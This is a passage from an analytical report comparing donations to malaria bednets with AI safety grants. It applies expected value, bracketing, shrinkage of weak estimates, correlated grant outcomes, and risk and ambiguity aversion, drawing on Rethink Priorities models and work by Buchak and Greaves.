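Bracketing supports nets in two of the four cases. In the last row, it does so because the donor knows less about the animals. Bracketing gives no verdict to a donor who is sure the animals will suffer, as in the second row, but a donor who thinks they will probably suffer and might benefit, as in the last row, can leave them out and buy nets. It is strange that a little extra doubt about whether the animals will suffer should be enough to remove them from the decision, when the worst estimate is −20 in both rows.

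Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future, because such attempts can backfire. In examples they take from the philosopher Simon Friederich, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens might help somebody make a weapon. If donors are clueless about the far-future effects of all such work, they should set those effects aside and help people they can identify.

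But reducing the risk from AI is partly a near-term cause, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. The safety programme in the first section's example lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it works and raises it by 1 point if it backfires. If the chance that it works is between 40% and 70%, it lowers the risk by 0.2 to 1.1 points on average, so it benefits people alive today on every admissible probability. With 8 billion people in the world, even a 0.2-point reduction averts 16 million expected deaths. A donor who brackets out the far future would still choose the programme over an ordinary aid grant.

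If the chance that it works could be as low as 30%, the average effect ranges from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.1. The donor then can't say whether the programme helps anybody, so bracketing favours aid. The verdict therefore depends on the first premise, because bracketing supports bednets only for donors who already think they know too little about a given AI grant to say that it does good on average.

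### Effects nobody has thought of

All these calculations include only effects that somebody has thought of. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, argues from *unawareness*, the fact that many possible consequences of an action have never occurred to us. He also helped propose bracketing.

He argues that to prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we must have reason to expect that an ideal judge who could take every possible consequence into account would give it the higher expected value. But he thinks our picture of the far future is too crude to tell us what such a judge would decide, so he concludes that we should suspend judgement about which action does more good overall.

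Adding a single item for "everything else" doesn't help, since nobody knows how likely it is or how good or bad it would be. We also can't assume that the effects we haven't thought of resemble those we have. The people who promoted tube wells in Bangladesh knew a lot about diarrhoea, but they didn't test for arsenic.

Critics have attacked both premises. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that we can sometimes predict what a better-informed judge would decide without listing the consequences ourselves. For example, a patient can expect a good doctor to recommend exercise without being able to explain all of its effects on the body. But doctors have seen many patients, and nobody has comparable experience of how things turn out over centuries. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when our understanding of a decision becomes too crude for us to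 trust our best guess. DiGiovanni recognises a version of this problem, but thinks our understanding is already too crude for decisions about the good of everyone.

The argument is far from settled. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* invited critiques of it, offering $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry, such as an original solution or a decisive objection.

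Donors are unaware of some possible effects of both bednets and AI safety work, but randomized trials give nets a real, though limited, advantage. The bednet trials counted deaths from any cause, so they could detect fatal harms that no one had thought to look for, as long as these happened to people in the trial before it ended. With AI safety grants, people have to think of a possible harm before they can look for it.

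This advantage covers children's survival over a few years and, with less certainty, the rest of their childhood. It doesn't extend to effects on their grandchildren, on the animals people eat or on humanity's chance of survival. A donor who cares mostly about people now in danger from malaria, or who accepts bracketing and doubts that AI grants do good on average, can reasonably regard nets as the safer choice. But a donor who rejects AI safety because its effects on the far future might be bad has to apply the same standard to nets, and nobody knows whether nets would meet it.

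## What a chance of harm does to expected value

Donors who are willing to act on their best guesses can compare bednets and AI safety grants by expected value. They subtract a grant's expected harm from its expected benefit, so they can calculate how large a chance of harm would make bednets the better choice.

### The break-even chance of harm

Let G be the good a grant does if it works, H the damage if it backfires, and b the certain benefit of spending the same money on aid. If the chance of harm is p, the grant's expected value is (1 − p)G − pH. This is greater than b when

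p < (G − b) / (G + H)

In the first section's example, the safety programme either lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points or raises it by 1, so G = 2 and H = 1. Suppose the aid does as much good as lowering that chance by half a point, so b = 0.5. The threshold is then 1.5 / 3, or 50%. The programme's chance of doing harm is 40%, which is below the threshold, so a donor who maximizes expected value should fund it. Real grants have far smaller effects, but dividing G, H and b by a million doesn't change the threshold.

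The threshold falls quickly if the harm is larger or the gain smaller. Here b is still 0.5.

| Gain (G) | Harm (H) | Chance of harm at which aid is equally good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

With a 40% chance of harm, the programme loses its lead if the true gain is 1.5 points instead of 2, or if the true harm is 1.75 points instead of 1. The donor therefore has less room for error about the gain.

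The formula leaves out grants that achieve nothing, which are the most common kind. If a grant has a probability q of having any effect, b / q replaces b, and p becomes the chance of harm if the grant has an effect. At q = 50%, the threshold in the example drops from 50% to 33%. At q = 25% it reaches zero, and below that aid has the higher expected value even if the grant never does harm.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

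The gain is usually a guess, and people tend to pick the option with the highest estimate. That option is probably overrated, even if the estimates are right on average. This problem is called the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates it with options that are all worth nothing. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest will almost always be too high. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the highest of three estimates will average 0.85 units, the highest of ten 1.5, and the highest of a hundred 2.5.

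The curse is worse where the evidence is poor. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies it to rankings of threats to humanity and finds that threats with large estimation errors are "unjustly rewarded in the ranking". A threat that people have measured accurately tends to rank below one they have overestimated eightfold. Bednets are at a similar disadvantage because the trial evidence makes them hard to overrate.

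The curse also affects estimates of harm. A proposal can reach the top of a funder's list because reviewers overrated its benefits or missed a way it could backfire. The donor should therefore expect the true gain to be smaller than estimated, and the true harm to be larger or more likely.

### Shrinking weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant with three five-star reviews to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate adjusted for this by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

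Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a *prior*, meaning what a donor would expect of an action before seeing the estimate. The donor then moves from the prior towards the estimate, and moves further if the estimate is more reliable. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves,

adjusted estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

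The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a grant is worth 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the error is as large as the estimate. With this prior, an estimate of X whose error is also X shrinks to X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 100 shrinks to about 0.01 and a claim of 10 to about 0.1. Karnofsky used this result against the argument that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

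The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with the charity Giving What We Can, accepted the need for such adjustments. But he pointed out that Karnofsky was criticising a bad way to calculate expected value, which is no reason to stop maximizing it. Ord also doubted that bell curves suit extreme cases, and the rule that bolder claims are worth less depends on bell curves. If a donor thinks a few actions have enormous effects, a bold claim keeps more of its value.

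The choice of prior can also change the answer a lot. A commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that this came from the best 5% of charities doing such work. If 95% of those charities lay within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, one in the middle would save a life for about $260, but if the range were ten-thousandfold, the figure would be about $4,500. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully state his own prior as a number and relied partly on intuition.

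### Whether shrinkage can turn good into bad

The adjusted estimate always lies between the prior mean and the original estimate. If the prior mean is zero, a positive estimate stays positive, however weak the evidence. Poorly supported estimates of harm shrink toward zero in the same way, so an estimate of −10 with a large error might become −1.

Adjusting a positive estimate can make it negative only if the donor's prior mean is negative. Suppose a donor thinks AI safety grants do one unit of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees an estimate of +5 with an error of 3. The adjusted estimate is −0.4. But this donor already believed that such grants do harm on average before applying the formula. The published guesses about how often AI safety work does harm can't supply that prior mean, because they don't include the size of the harm.

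Shrinkage can still make aid the better choice without changing the sign of the programme's expected value. In the example, the programme's expected value is 0.8 points and aid's is 0.5, so the programme must keep at least 62.5% of its estimated value to stay ahead. With a prior mean of zero, it does so only if the standard deviation of the error is less than about 77% of the prior's. Probably nobody can judge AI safety grants that accurately. The estimate for aid should shrink too, as GiveWell's estimate for deworming did, but the estimate for nets should shrink much less.

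This is a good argument for proven aid when the two options look about equally valuable, but it has little to do with the risk of doing harm, because it would apply equally to a poorly studied grant that could never hurt anyone.

The expected value can also change sign if the donor reduces the estimated gain but not the estimated harm. In the example, the programme becomes bad on average once the gain falls below two-thirds of a point, because 0.6 × 0.67 is about equal to 0.4 × 1. Karnofsky's formula adjusts the average of all the outcomes, so it doesn't reduce the gain separately. The optimizer's curse gives some reason to do so, though how much to reduce it is a matter of judgement.

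### Simulating projects that backfire

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cross-cause model that compares work on global health, animal welfare and human extinction. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity. The software picks values at random from these ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. In each run, it also picks at random whether a project works, does nothing or backfires.

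The default settings give a very large AI project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good. The overall chance of harm is therefore only about 0.8%. The expected value, as a share of what a success would achieve, is

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.6%

These settings make the project good on average. But when Rethink Priorities included a long future, the average from 150,000 runs kept switching between positive and negative. Nearly all the value came from rare runs in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads through space, so a few extra successes or backfires among those runs could change the sign. The average stabilized only after billions of runs. The swings show how poorly anyone can predict what a single project will achieve, but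 they aren't evidence that AI safety does harm on average.

Rethink Priorities identified a more serious problem, which extra runs can't fix. The software samples each quantity independently, but the chance of backfire might be higher in the futures where most is at stake. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one worth 1 unit and the other 1,000. A project either succeeds or backfires, and a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good. If the chance of backfire is 50% in both futures, the project is worth about +175 units on average. If the chance is 10% in the small future and 90% in the large one, the average chance is still 50%, but the project is worth about −85 units. Rethink Priorities warned that a link between backfire and the speed of space settlement could make the value "massively negative", though it had no particular reason to expect such a link.

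### Results for the next few generations

Laura Duffy (2023) of Rethink Priorities counted only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years. She compared bednets with twelve hypothetical projects to reduce the risk of extinction and other catastrophes, each costing $100 million. If they worked, the three below would each lower extinction risk by 0.005 to 0.05 percentage points per $1 billion spent.

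| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Overall chance of harm | Years of healthy life gained per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seldom has an effect, direction unclear | 20% | 55% | 9% | 13 |
| Usually has an effect, direction unclear | 90% | 55% | 40.5% | 88 |
| Usually has an effect, usually good | 90% | 90% | 9% | 188 |
| Bednets | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19 |

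The first and third projects have the same overall chance of harm, but the first does worse than nets and the third does about ten times better than nets. The second is more than four times as likely to do harm as the first, yet it also beats nets. The first project's main weakness is its 80% chance of achieving nothing. A donor who judged these projects only by their chance of harm would rank them badly.

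Duffy treated estimates within a factor of ten of each other as comparable, because so many of the inputs were guesses. By that standard, the first two projects are roughly as good as nets. She also acknowledged that some of her assumptions favoured the risky projects. She designed all of these projects to be good on average, and assumed that a backfire would never do more harm than a success would do good. The second project would be bad on average if a backfire did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a success did good.

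Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, also by Duffy, shows how little expected value penalizes risk. It compares a cautious project to reduce extinction risk with one that is less likely to work and more likely to backfire, but would achieve more if it succeeded. The riskier project has the higher expected value, whether its effects last for centuries or tens of thousands of years. Both projects have a higher expected value than bed nets. Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can reverse these rankings, as the next section explains.

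In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a new model along with a fund that divides donations between causes. Users who are sceptical of the very best outcomes can have the model give less weight to everything above the 97.5th percentile. An outcome at the 99th percentile then counts for about a hundredth as much as one at the 97.5th. Rethink Priorities explains that this setting can make funds that work on global catastrophes look harmful on average, but hardly changes the result for GiveWell. Almost all the expected value of the catastrophe funds comes from the outcomes that the setting discounts.

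This can happen when a donor shrinks the gains and leaves the harms alone. A donor who trusts the extreme outcomes will find these funds far better than bednets, while one who ignores them may think the same funds do harm, even if the two agree about everything else. Rethink Priorities deals with such disagreements by combining 14 sets of moral and empirical views, some of which give no weight to the far future. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, to global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk funds.

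### A hundred coin flips

A donor may mind the chance of harm less if a fund makes many grants, since the good grants should outweigh the bad. Linch, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, described this reasoning by comparing grants to flips of a slightly biased coin, then gave reasons it might not hold.

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants. Each has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, and the results are independent. Each grant's expected value is 0.2 units, so the total's is 20. The standard deviation of one grant is √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98, and that of the total is ten times as large, or 9.8. The fund would have to fall about two standard deviations below its average to do net harm, which has about a 2% chance of happening.

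But a fund's grants aren't independent, because the same people choose them for similar reasons. Linch gave the example of grants for recruiting people into AI safety. There are several reasons to think recruiting helps, but if a few shared assumptions are wrong, almost all such grants could advance capabilities more than safety.

Suppose the correlation between any two grants is 0.2. This means that if one grant turns out well, the chance that another does rises from 60% to 68%, and if one turns out badly, it falls to 48%. The standard deviation of the total is then

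9.8 × √(1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 44.7

The average is still 20, but the chance of doing net harm is now about one in three. Making more grants hardly helps.

| Correlation between grants | Chance of net harm, 100 grants | Chance of net harm, 1,000 grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.05 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 32% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

A donor who cares only about expected value can ignore this table, since a fund of 100 grants is worth 20 units on average in every row, but the differences between rows may matter a great deal to other donors. Linch suggested that people in this position think less about their own impact and more about what everyone who reasons as they do will achieve together. That makes sense if their mistakes are mostly independent, but not if shared assumptions could lead the whole group to make the same mistake.

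Linch also worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out all the good the others had done. Suppose the 100 grants are independent again, but each also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 × 1,000 / 5,000 = 20 units, which cancels the fund's entire expected benefit. Yet the chance that any of the grants causes a disaster is only about 2%, and the fund's total will still be positive about 95% of the time.

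A matching 1 in 5,000 chance of a success worth 1,000 units would restore the average to 20. It would be hard to tell from a fund's record which of these chances it was taking, because about 96% of funds that took both would have neither a disaster nor a great success in 100 grants.

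## Risk aversion about the world and about one's own impact

Many people turn down gambles that would pay off on average. A donor who feels this way about charity seems to have a reason to give up some expected benefit to avoid a bad outcome, as the fourth premise requires. But that outcome could be a catastrophe in the world or a donation that achieves nothing or does harm. In the first section's example, a donor who mainly fears the catastrophe should fund the safety programme, while one who mainly fears that their own gift will go wrong should fund aid.

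### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Economists usually explain risk aversion by saying that each extra dollar is worth less to us than the last. That explanation doesn't transfer well to charity, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, people can be cautious even when every extra unit is worth the same.

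Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates it with a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 units in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, and the chances are 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected value is 4 units. You can reach the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement. You are sure of at least 2 units, you have an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and you have a 40% chance of another 3 on top of that:

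2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4

A risk-averse person replaces each probability p in this sum with a smaller weight, r(p). The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p², the trip is worth

2 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 3 = 3.12

This person would swap the trip for any guaranteed benefit worth more than 3.12 units. Buchak doesn't think every rational person must use the same r. Squaring the probability is fairly cautious, since it makes a coin flip between 100 units and nothing worth only 25.

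### The example judged by the state of the world

Suppose a world without an AI catastrophe is worth 100 units and a world with one is worth 0. Without the safety programme, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. The programme has a 60% chance of raising this to 92% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 89%, so the average chance with the programme is 90.8%. A donor who cares only about how the world turns out needs to know only that average.

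- Without the programme: 0.9² × 100 = 81
- With the programme: 0.908² × 100 ≈ 82.45

The programme is therefore worth about +1.45 units, compared with +0.5 for aid that does half a unit of good whether or not a catastrophe happens. On expected value the figures were +0.8 and +0.5, so risk aversion about the world increases the programme's advantage over aid.

The lead grows because the catastrophe is the worst outcome, and risk-averse people care most about the worst outcomes. Starting from a 10% risk, each percentage point that the programme removes, or adds by backfiring, counts for about 1.8 times as much as in an expected-value calculation. By the last section's break-even formula, the programme beats this aid in expected value as long as its chance of doing harm is below 50%. A donor who is risk-averse about the world can accept up to about 57%.

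### The example judged by the donor's own difference

Now suppose the donor considers only what their gift changed. The programme has a 60% chance of working, and if it works, it has a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The donor's chance of averting a catastrophe is therefore 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%. If the programme doesn't work, it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the donor's chance of causing one is 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%.

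| What the gift changes | Value | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It averts a catastrophe | +100 | 1.2% |
| Nothing | 0 | 98.4% |
| It causes a catastrophe | −100 | 0.4% |

These figures are for a programme that only averts catastrophes in the good case and only adds them in the bad one. A real programme might prevent one accident and contribute to another. The chance of preventing a catastrophe and the chance of contributing to one would then both be higher for the same average effect, and this donor would like the programme even less.

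The expected value is still 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8. For the risk-weighted value, start from −100. There is a 99.6% chance of getting at least 100 more than that, and a 1.2% chance of getting another 100:

−100 + 0.996² × 100 + 0.012² × 100 ≈ −0.78

Squaring makes the 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe count as about 0.8%, and the 1.2% chance of averting one count as only about 0.014%. The donor therefore regards the programme as worse than keeping the money, and much worse than aid that is certain to be worth 0.5.

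The two calculations use the same programme and the same function r, and differ only in what the donor is cautious about. The case for aid therefore depends on *difference-making risk aversion*, giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action does nothing or does harm. Hilary Greaves made the same point about work to prevent extinction, telling 80,000 Hours that somebody who wants to be sure of making a difference shouldn't do it, because the chance that one person's contribution tips the balance is "minuscule". She added that people normally mean something else by risk aversion.

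Even slight risk aversion of this kind changes the choice. If r(p) = p^1.06, the donor values a coin flip for 100 units at about 48 instead of 50, and already prefers aid to the programme. At an exponent of 1.21, the donor considers the programme worse than doing nothing.

Difference-making risk aversion can favour aid even when there is no chance of backfire. Suppose the programme could never do harm and had the same 1.2% chance of averting a catastrophe. With r(p) = p², it would be worth about 0.014 units, still far less than aid. This attitude lowers the value of grants that are likely to fail as well as those that might do harm, and most AI safety grants fail. A donor who has it can therefore reject nearly all of them without the first premise.

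The attitude also counts against small gifts to bednet charities. By GiveWell's figures for Uganda, about 1,200 nets avert one death, so a donor who buys one net has roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of doing so. The square of that chance is less than one in a million. Nets also prevent much illness, and somebody who buys 100,000 of them can be almost certain of saving lives. But a small donor who consistently wanted to be sure of making a difference might do better to give cash to a poor family.

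### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak reaches a similar result about the state of the world by comparing three sorts of programme. A "steady increase" programme, such as bednets, brings a small, nearly certain benefit. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of something terrible, such as a nuclear war. An "existential lottery ticket", such as SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars, raises the chance of something wonderful. She sets the numbers so that each programme adds one unit on average.

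A risk-averse donor ranks the insurance first, steady aid second and the lottery ticket last, while a donor who likes risk reverses the order. Neither puts steady aid first, which Buchak calls surprising. A donor so cautious that they consider only the worst case might be an exception. Insurance that makes nuclear war less likely doesn't make the war less terrible if it happens, so that donor might prefer a programme that improves life slightly in every case, including war.

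The ranking assumes that the three programmes do equally well on average, and it could change if they don't. It also assumes that the insurance works to some degree. An AI safety grant that might backfire is insurance only if it lowers the risk on average, as the programme in the example does.

Buchak shows that it can make sense for a cautious donor to split money between two charities that might each do better or worse than expected, especially if one tends to succeed when the other fails. But if one of them insures against a danger the world already faces, a donor who is cautious about how the world goes may have reason to give it everything. Splitting also doesn't help a donor who is cautious about the difference they make, at least in the running example. If half the money has half the effect, an equal split between the programme and aid is worth about −0.15 units to this donor, compared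 with 0.5 for giving everything to aid.

### Objections to wanting a sure difference

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that difference-making risk aversion isn't really benevolence. On their definition, a purely benevolent person prefers one option to another exactly when it is better for the world. Wanting to make the most difference usually leads to the same choices, but the two motives can conflict. In their example, Jon hears of a landslide. If it is mild, he can save two people and one other will die. If it is severe, he can save six and 14 will die. Someone who wants above all to make a big difference would hope that it was severe.

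Jon's wish is ugly but harmless, since he can't choose how bad the landslide is. But under uncertainty, the same outlook can affect what people do. Greaves and colleagues show this with a coin toss example, to which this report adds numbers.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | | |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
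| B | 10 | 25 | 0 | +25 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20 units, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B is better for the world because it *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels. But A is certain to make a difference of 10 units, while B has an even chance of making a difference of 25 or none. With r(p) = p², the donor values A's difference at 10 and B's at 6.25, and so picks A, even though it is worse for the world.

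The running example contains a mistake of the same kind. If the only options are funding the safety programme and keeping the money, a donor who is cautious about the difference they make keeps the money, because they value the programme at −0.78 and keeping the money at zero. Yet the programme raises the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 90.8%, with no offsetting loss. The choice between the programme and aid is less clear. Aid leaves the world half a unit better off whether or not a catastrophe happens, so neither option dominates the other.

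Their other main objection is that people who each avoid risk can together do less good than if they had all taken it. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does some harm, say the equivalent of losing half a life. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will work. With r(p) = p², each values the risky project at 1 life and the safe one at 1.5, so both choose the safe project and together do as much good as saving three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

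Well-meaning people can fail to get the best result for other reasons. Two friends who both prefer curry may end up eating pizza because each expects to find the other at the pizza place. A phone call would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, who already know everything relevant and would have to change what they care about. Greaves and colleagues prove that people with the same values and the same probabilities, who all maximize expected value, can always avoid Rio and Renzo's problem. They admit that their argument isn't fully conclusive, since someone could deny that benevolence has to work well for groups.

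The case has a counterpart in AI safety. Suppose ten donors could each back a different approach, exactly one of which will work and do 100 units of good. Each donor could instead buy aid that does 5 units of good. A one-in-ten chance of doing 100 units is worth 10 on average, but only 1 to a donor who squares the probability. If all ten donors square the probability, they all buy aid and do 50 units of good in total, although they would have been certain to do 100 if each had backed a different approach.

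This objection depends on one approach succeeding when the others fail. If a mistake shared by the whole field would make all ten approaches useless, backing them all doesn't guarantee a success, and the donors' caution is easier to defend. The correlations between grants discussed in the last section therefore weaken this objection, but not the one about the coin toss.

### Unknown probabilities

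A donor might accept known risks but distrust probabilities that are mostly guesses. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people offered $100 for drawing a particular colour prefer the first urn, whichever colour wins. This is *ambiguity aversion*, and it seems to apply to the choice between bednets and AI grants.

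One model of ambiguity aversion uses the ranges of probabilities introduced earlier for cluelessness. The donor values an option by adding its highest expected value within the range, weighted by α, to its lowest, weighted by 1 − α. A donor whose α is below 0.5 is ambiguity-averse. If the safety programme's chance of working is between 40% and 70%, as before, its expected value is between 0.2 and 1.1 units. The programme then beats aid at α = 0.5 (0.65 units) but not at α = 0.25 (0.425 units).

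Buchak finds that, of these attitudes, only ambiguity aversion can lead a donor to rank steady aid above both insurance and lottery tickets. A donor who is also risk-averse may still rank insurance first. But in her example, the donor's own programme is the only source of ambiguity, so funding it makes the whole world more ambiguous.

Greaves and colleagues point out that the world is already very ambiguous, because nobody knows how likely extinction is. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 5% and 15%, and a grant would remove a tenth of that risk. If a world with a catastrophe is worth 0 units and one without is worth 100, the expected value of the world is between 85 and 95 units without the grant and between 86.5 and 95.5 with it. The low end rises by 1.5 units and the high end by only 0.5, so a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the world has an extra reason to make the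 grant. The range would widen instead if the grant was most likely to backfire when the risk was highest, but Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to expect such work to increase the ambiguity.

So this argument for aid also depends on caring about the difference one makes oneself. It has one advantage over the argument from risk, since Greaves and colleagues find that an ambiguity-averse donor need never choose a stochastically dominated option. But such donors can still do less good as a group. Suppose one person bets on black and another on red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5 lives. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. Two people who dislike ambiguity enough will both choose the known urn and save 10 lives, even though they would certainly have done more good by both choosing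 the unknown urn.

### What can be said for it

The most natural defence of risk aversion about one's own impact is that people want their lives to mean something. A donor who pays for enough bednets will keep some children alive, whereas one who funds AI safety will very probably make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, and may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing.

Greaves and colleagues think this explains a lot of real giving. They doubt that it justifies much, because most of these donors want a meaningful life through benevolence, and a preference that goes against benevolence is a strange way to get one. This objection applies to donors who believe they are only trying to do good, but it is weaker against someone who says openly that they want to have helped somebody and accepts the loss in expected good. In the running example, that loss is 0.3 units, equivalent to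 24 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. An ordinary grant has a far smaller effect, but the loss would be proportionally the same.

A more practical defence is that the preference is a useful rule of thumb. Donors can't observe the state of the whole world, but they can sometimes see what their own money did, and insisting on a visible result protects them from overoptimistic estimates. It is sensible to worry about such estimates, but donors can shrink those that rest on weak evidence, as in the last section, without treating a small chance of a large benefit as almost worthless.

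*Better difference-making views* tries to repair the preference itself. One suggestion is to stop comparing outcomes event by event. On a natural reading, the donor would instead compare the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, then the next worst, and so on up to the best. In the coin toss, option A then improves both the lower and the upper outcome by 10 units, while B improves the lower by 10 and the upper by 15, so the donor correctly prefers B.

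Under this repair, the safety programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.2%, so the donor counts a 0.8% chance of gaining 100 units and no chance of a loss. The programme is better than nothing, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.0064 units, still far less than aid. The repaired view favours aid because the programme so rarely makes a difference. The possibility of backfire matters only because it lowers the programme's average benefit. The repair also fails to prevent the ten donors from all choosing aid.

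Another suggestion is to stop comparing each option with doing nothing. *Better difference-making views* acknowledges that most versions of this approach let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. They could also favour risky bets even more than expected value does, the opposite of what a cautious donor wants.

Buchak asks whether giving is something each person does alone or something "we" do together, which may matter more than any of these repairs. If it is collective, donors should ask what difference all their money will make, and a whole field is much more likely to avert a catastrophe than a single grant is. Greaves and colleagues note that a group that is cautious about its joint impact avoids the problem Rio and Renzo faced. But they wonder why the group should include only two people, or any number short of everyone. If it includes everyone, the donors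 are back to risk aversion about the world.

### How the attitudes reorder real causes

Laura Duffy applied these attitudes to several causes in her 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, whose expected-value results appeared in the last section. She considered a cautious and a risky project to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similar disaster. Each project had two versions, one with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and one with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

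The table gives some of the scores, which are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000 spent, and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Risk to the world | Risk to own impact | Mild ambiguity aversion | Stronger ambiguity aversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
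| Risky, longer effects | 5 | 4 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Cautious, longer effects | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Cautious, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential-risk projects are at least roughly as good as bednets for a donor who is averse to bad states of the world, but a moderate aversion to risk in one's own impact makes all four worse than doing nothing. The running example shows the same reversal, but it uses two invented percentages rather than a range of inputs.

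Ambiguity aversion has a more selective effect. In these columns, Duffy counts lowering the probability of catastrophe as an achievement even if no catastrophe would have happened. Under the stronger version, the two risky projects score as harmful, but the cautious ones still score higher than bednets. Combining strong ambiguity aversion with aversion to bad states of the world gives the same result, except that the cautious project with shorter effects only equals bednets. A donor who is averse to ambiguity therefore has a reason to look for safety projects that fairly clearly do more good than harm before giving up on the field.

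What counts as a difference also matters in the running example. If the donor counts changes in probability, the programme offers a 60% chance of +2 units and a 40% chance of −1. With r(p) = p², it is worth −1 + 0.6² × 3 = +0.08, compared with −0.78 before. Aid is still better, but a less risk-averse donor could now choose the programme. It beats aid if the exponent in r(p) is below about 1.36, up from about 1.06 when only averted catastrophes counted.

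Duffy illustrates the level of caution with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. On expected value, you should gamble once the chance exceeds 1%. A donor who would want at least a 3% chance before gambling is already too averse to risk in their own impact to support any of the four projects. Someone who squares probabilities, using r(p) = p², would want 10%, which is a good deal more cautious than a donor needs to be to reject all four.

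The attitude doesn't favour all aid either. Duffy also assessed lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, which has about a 24% chance of success and is roughly as good as bednets on average. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cuts its relative value by at least half. Another model gives extra weight to harm based on its size rather than its rank among the outcomes. At the most cautious setting tested, that model makes even the hen campaigns look harmful.

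Many of the inputs were guesses, and the study left out side effects and the benefits of splitting donations. A revision in November 2023 made the cautious existential-risk projects look worse in the model that penalises large harms, but the broad pattern stayed the same. Rethink Priorities has since said that no argument for any one of these theories is decisive, and that it plans to use risk-weighted theories alongside expected value to find options that do well under several theories.

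### Futures worse than extinction

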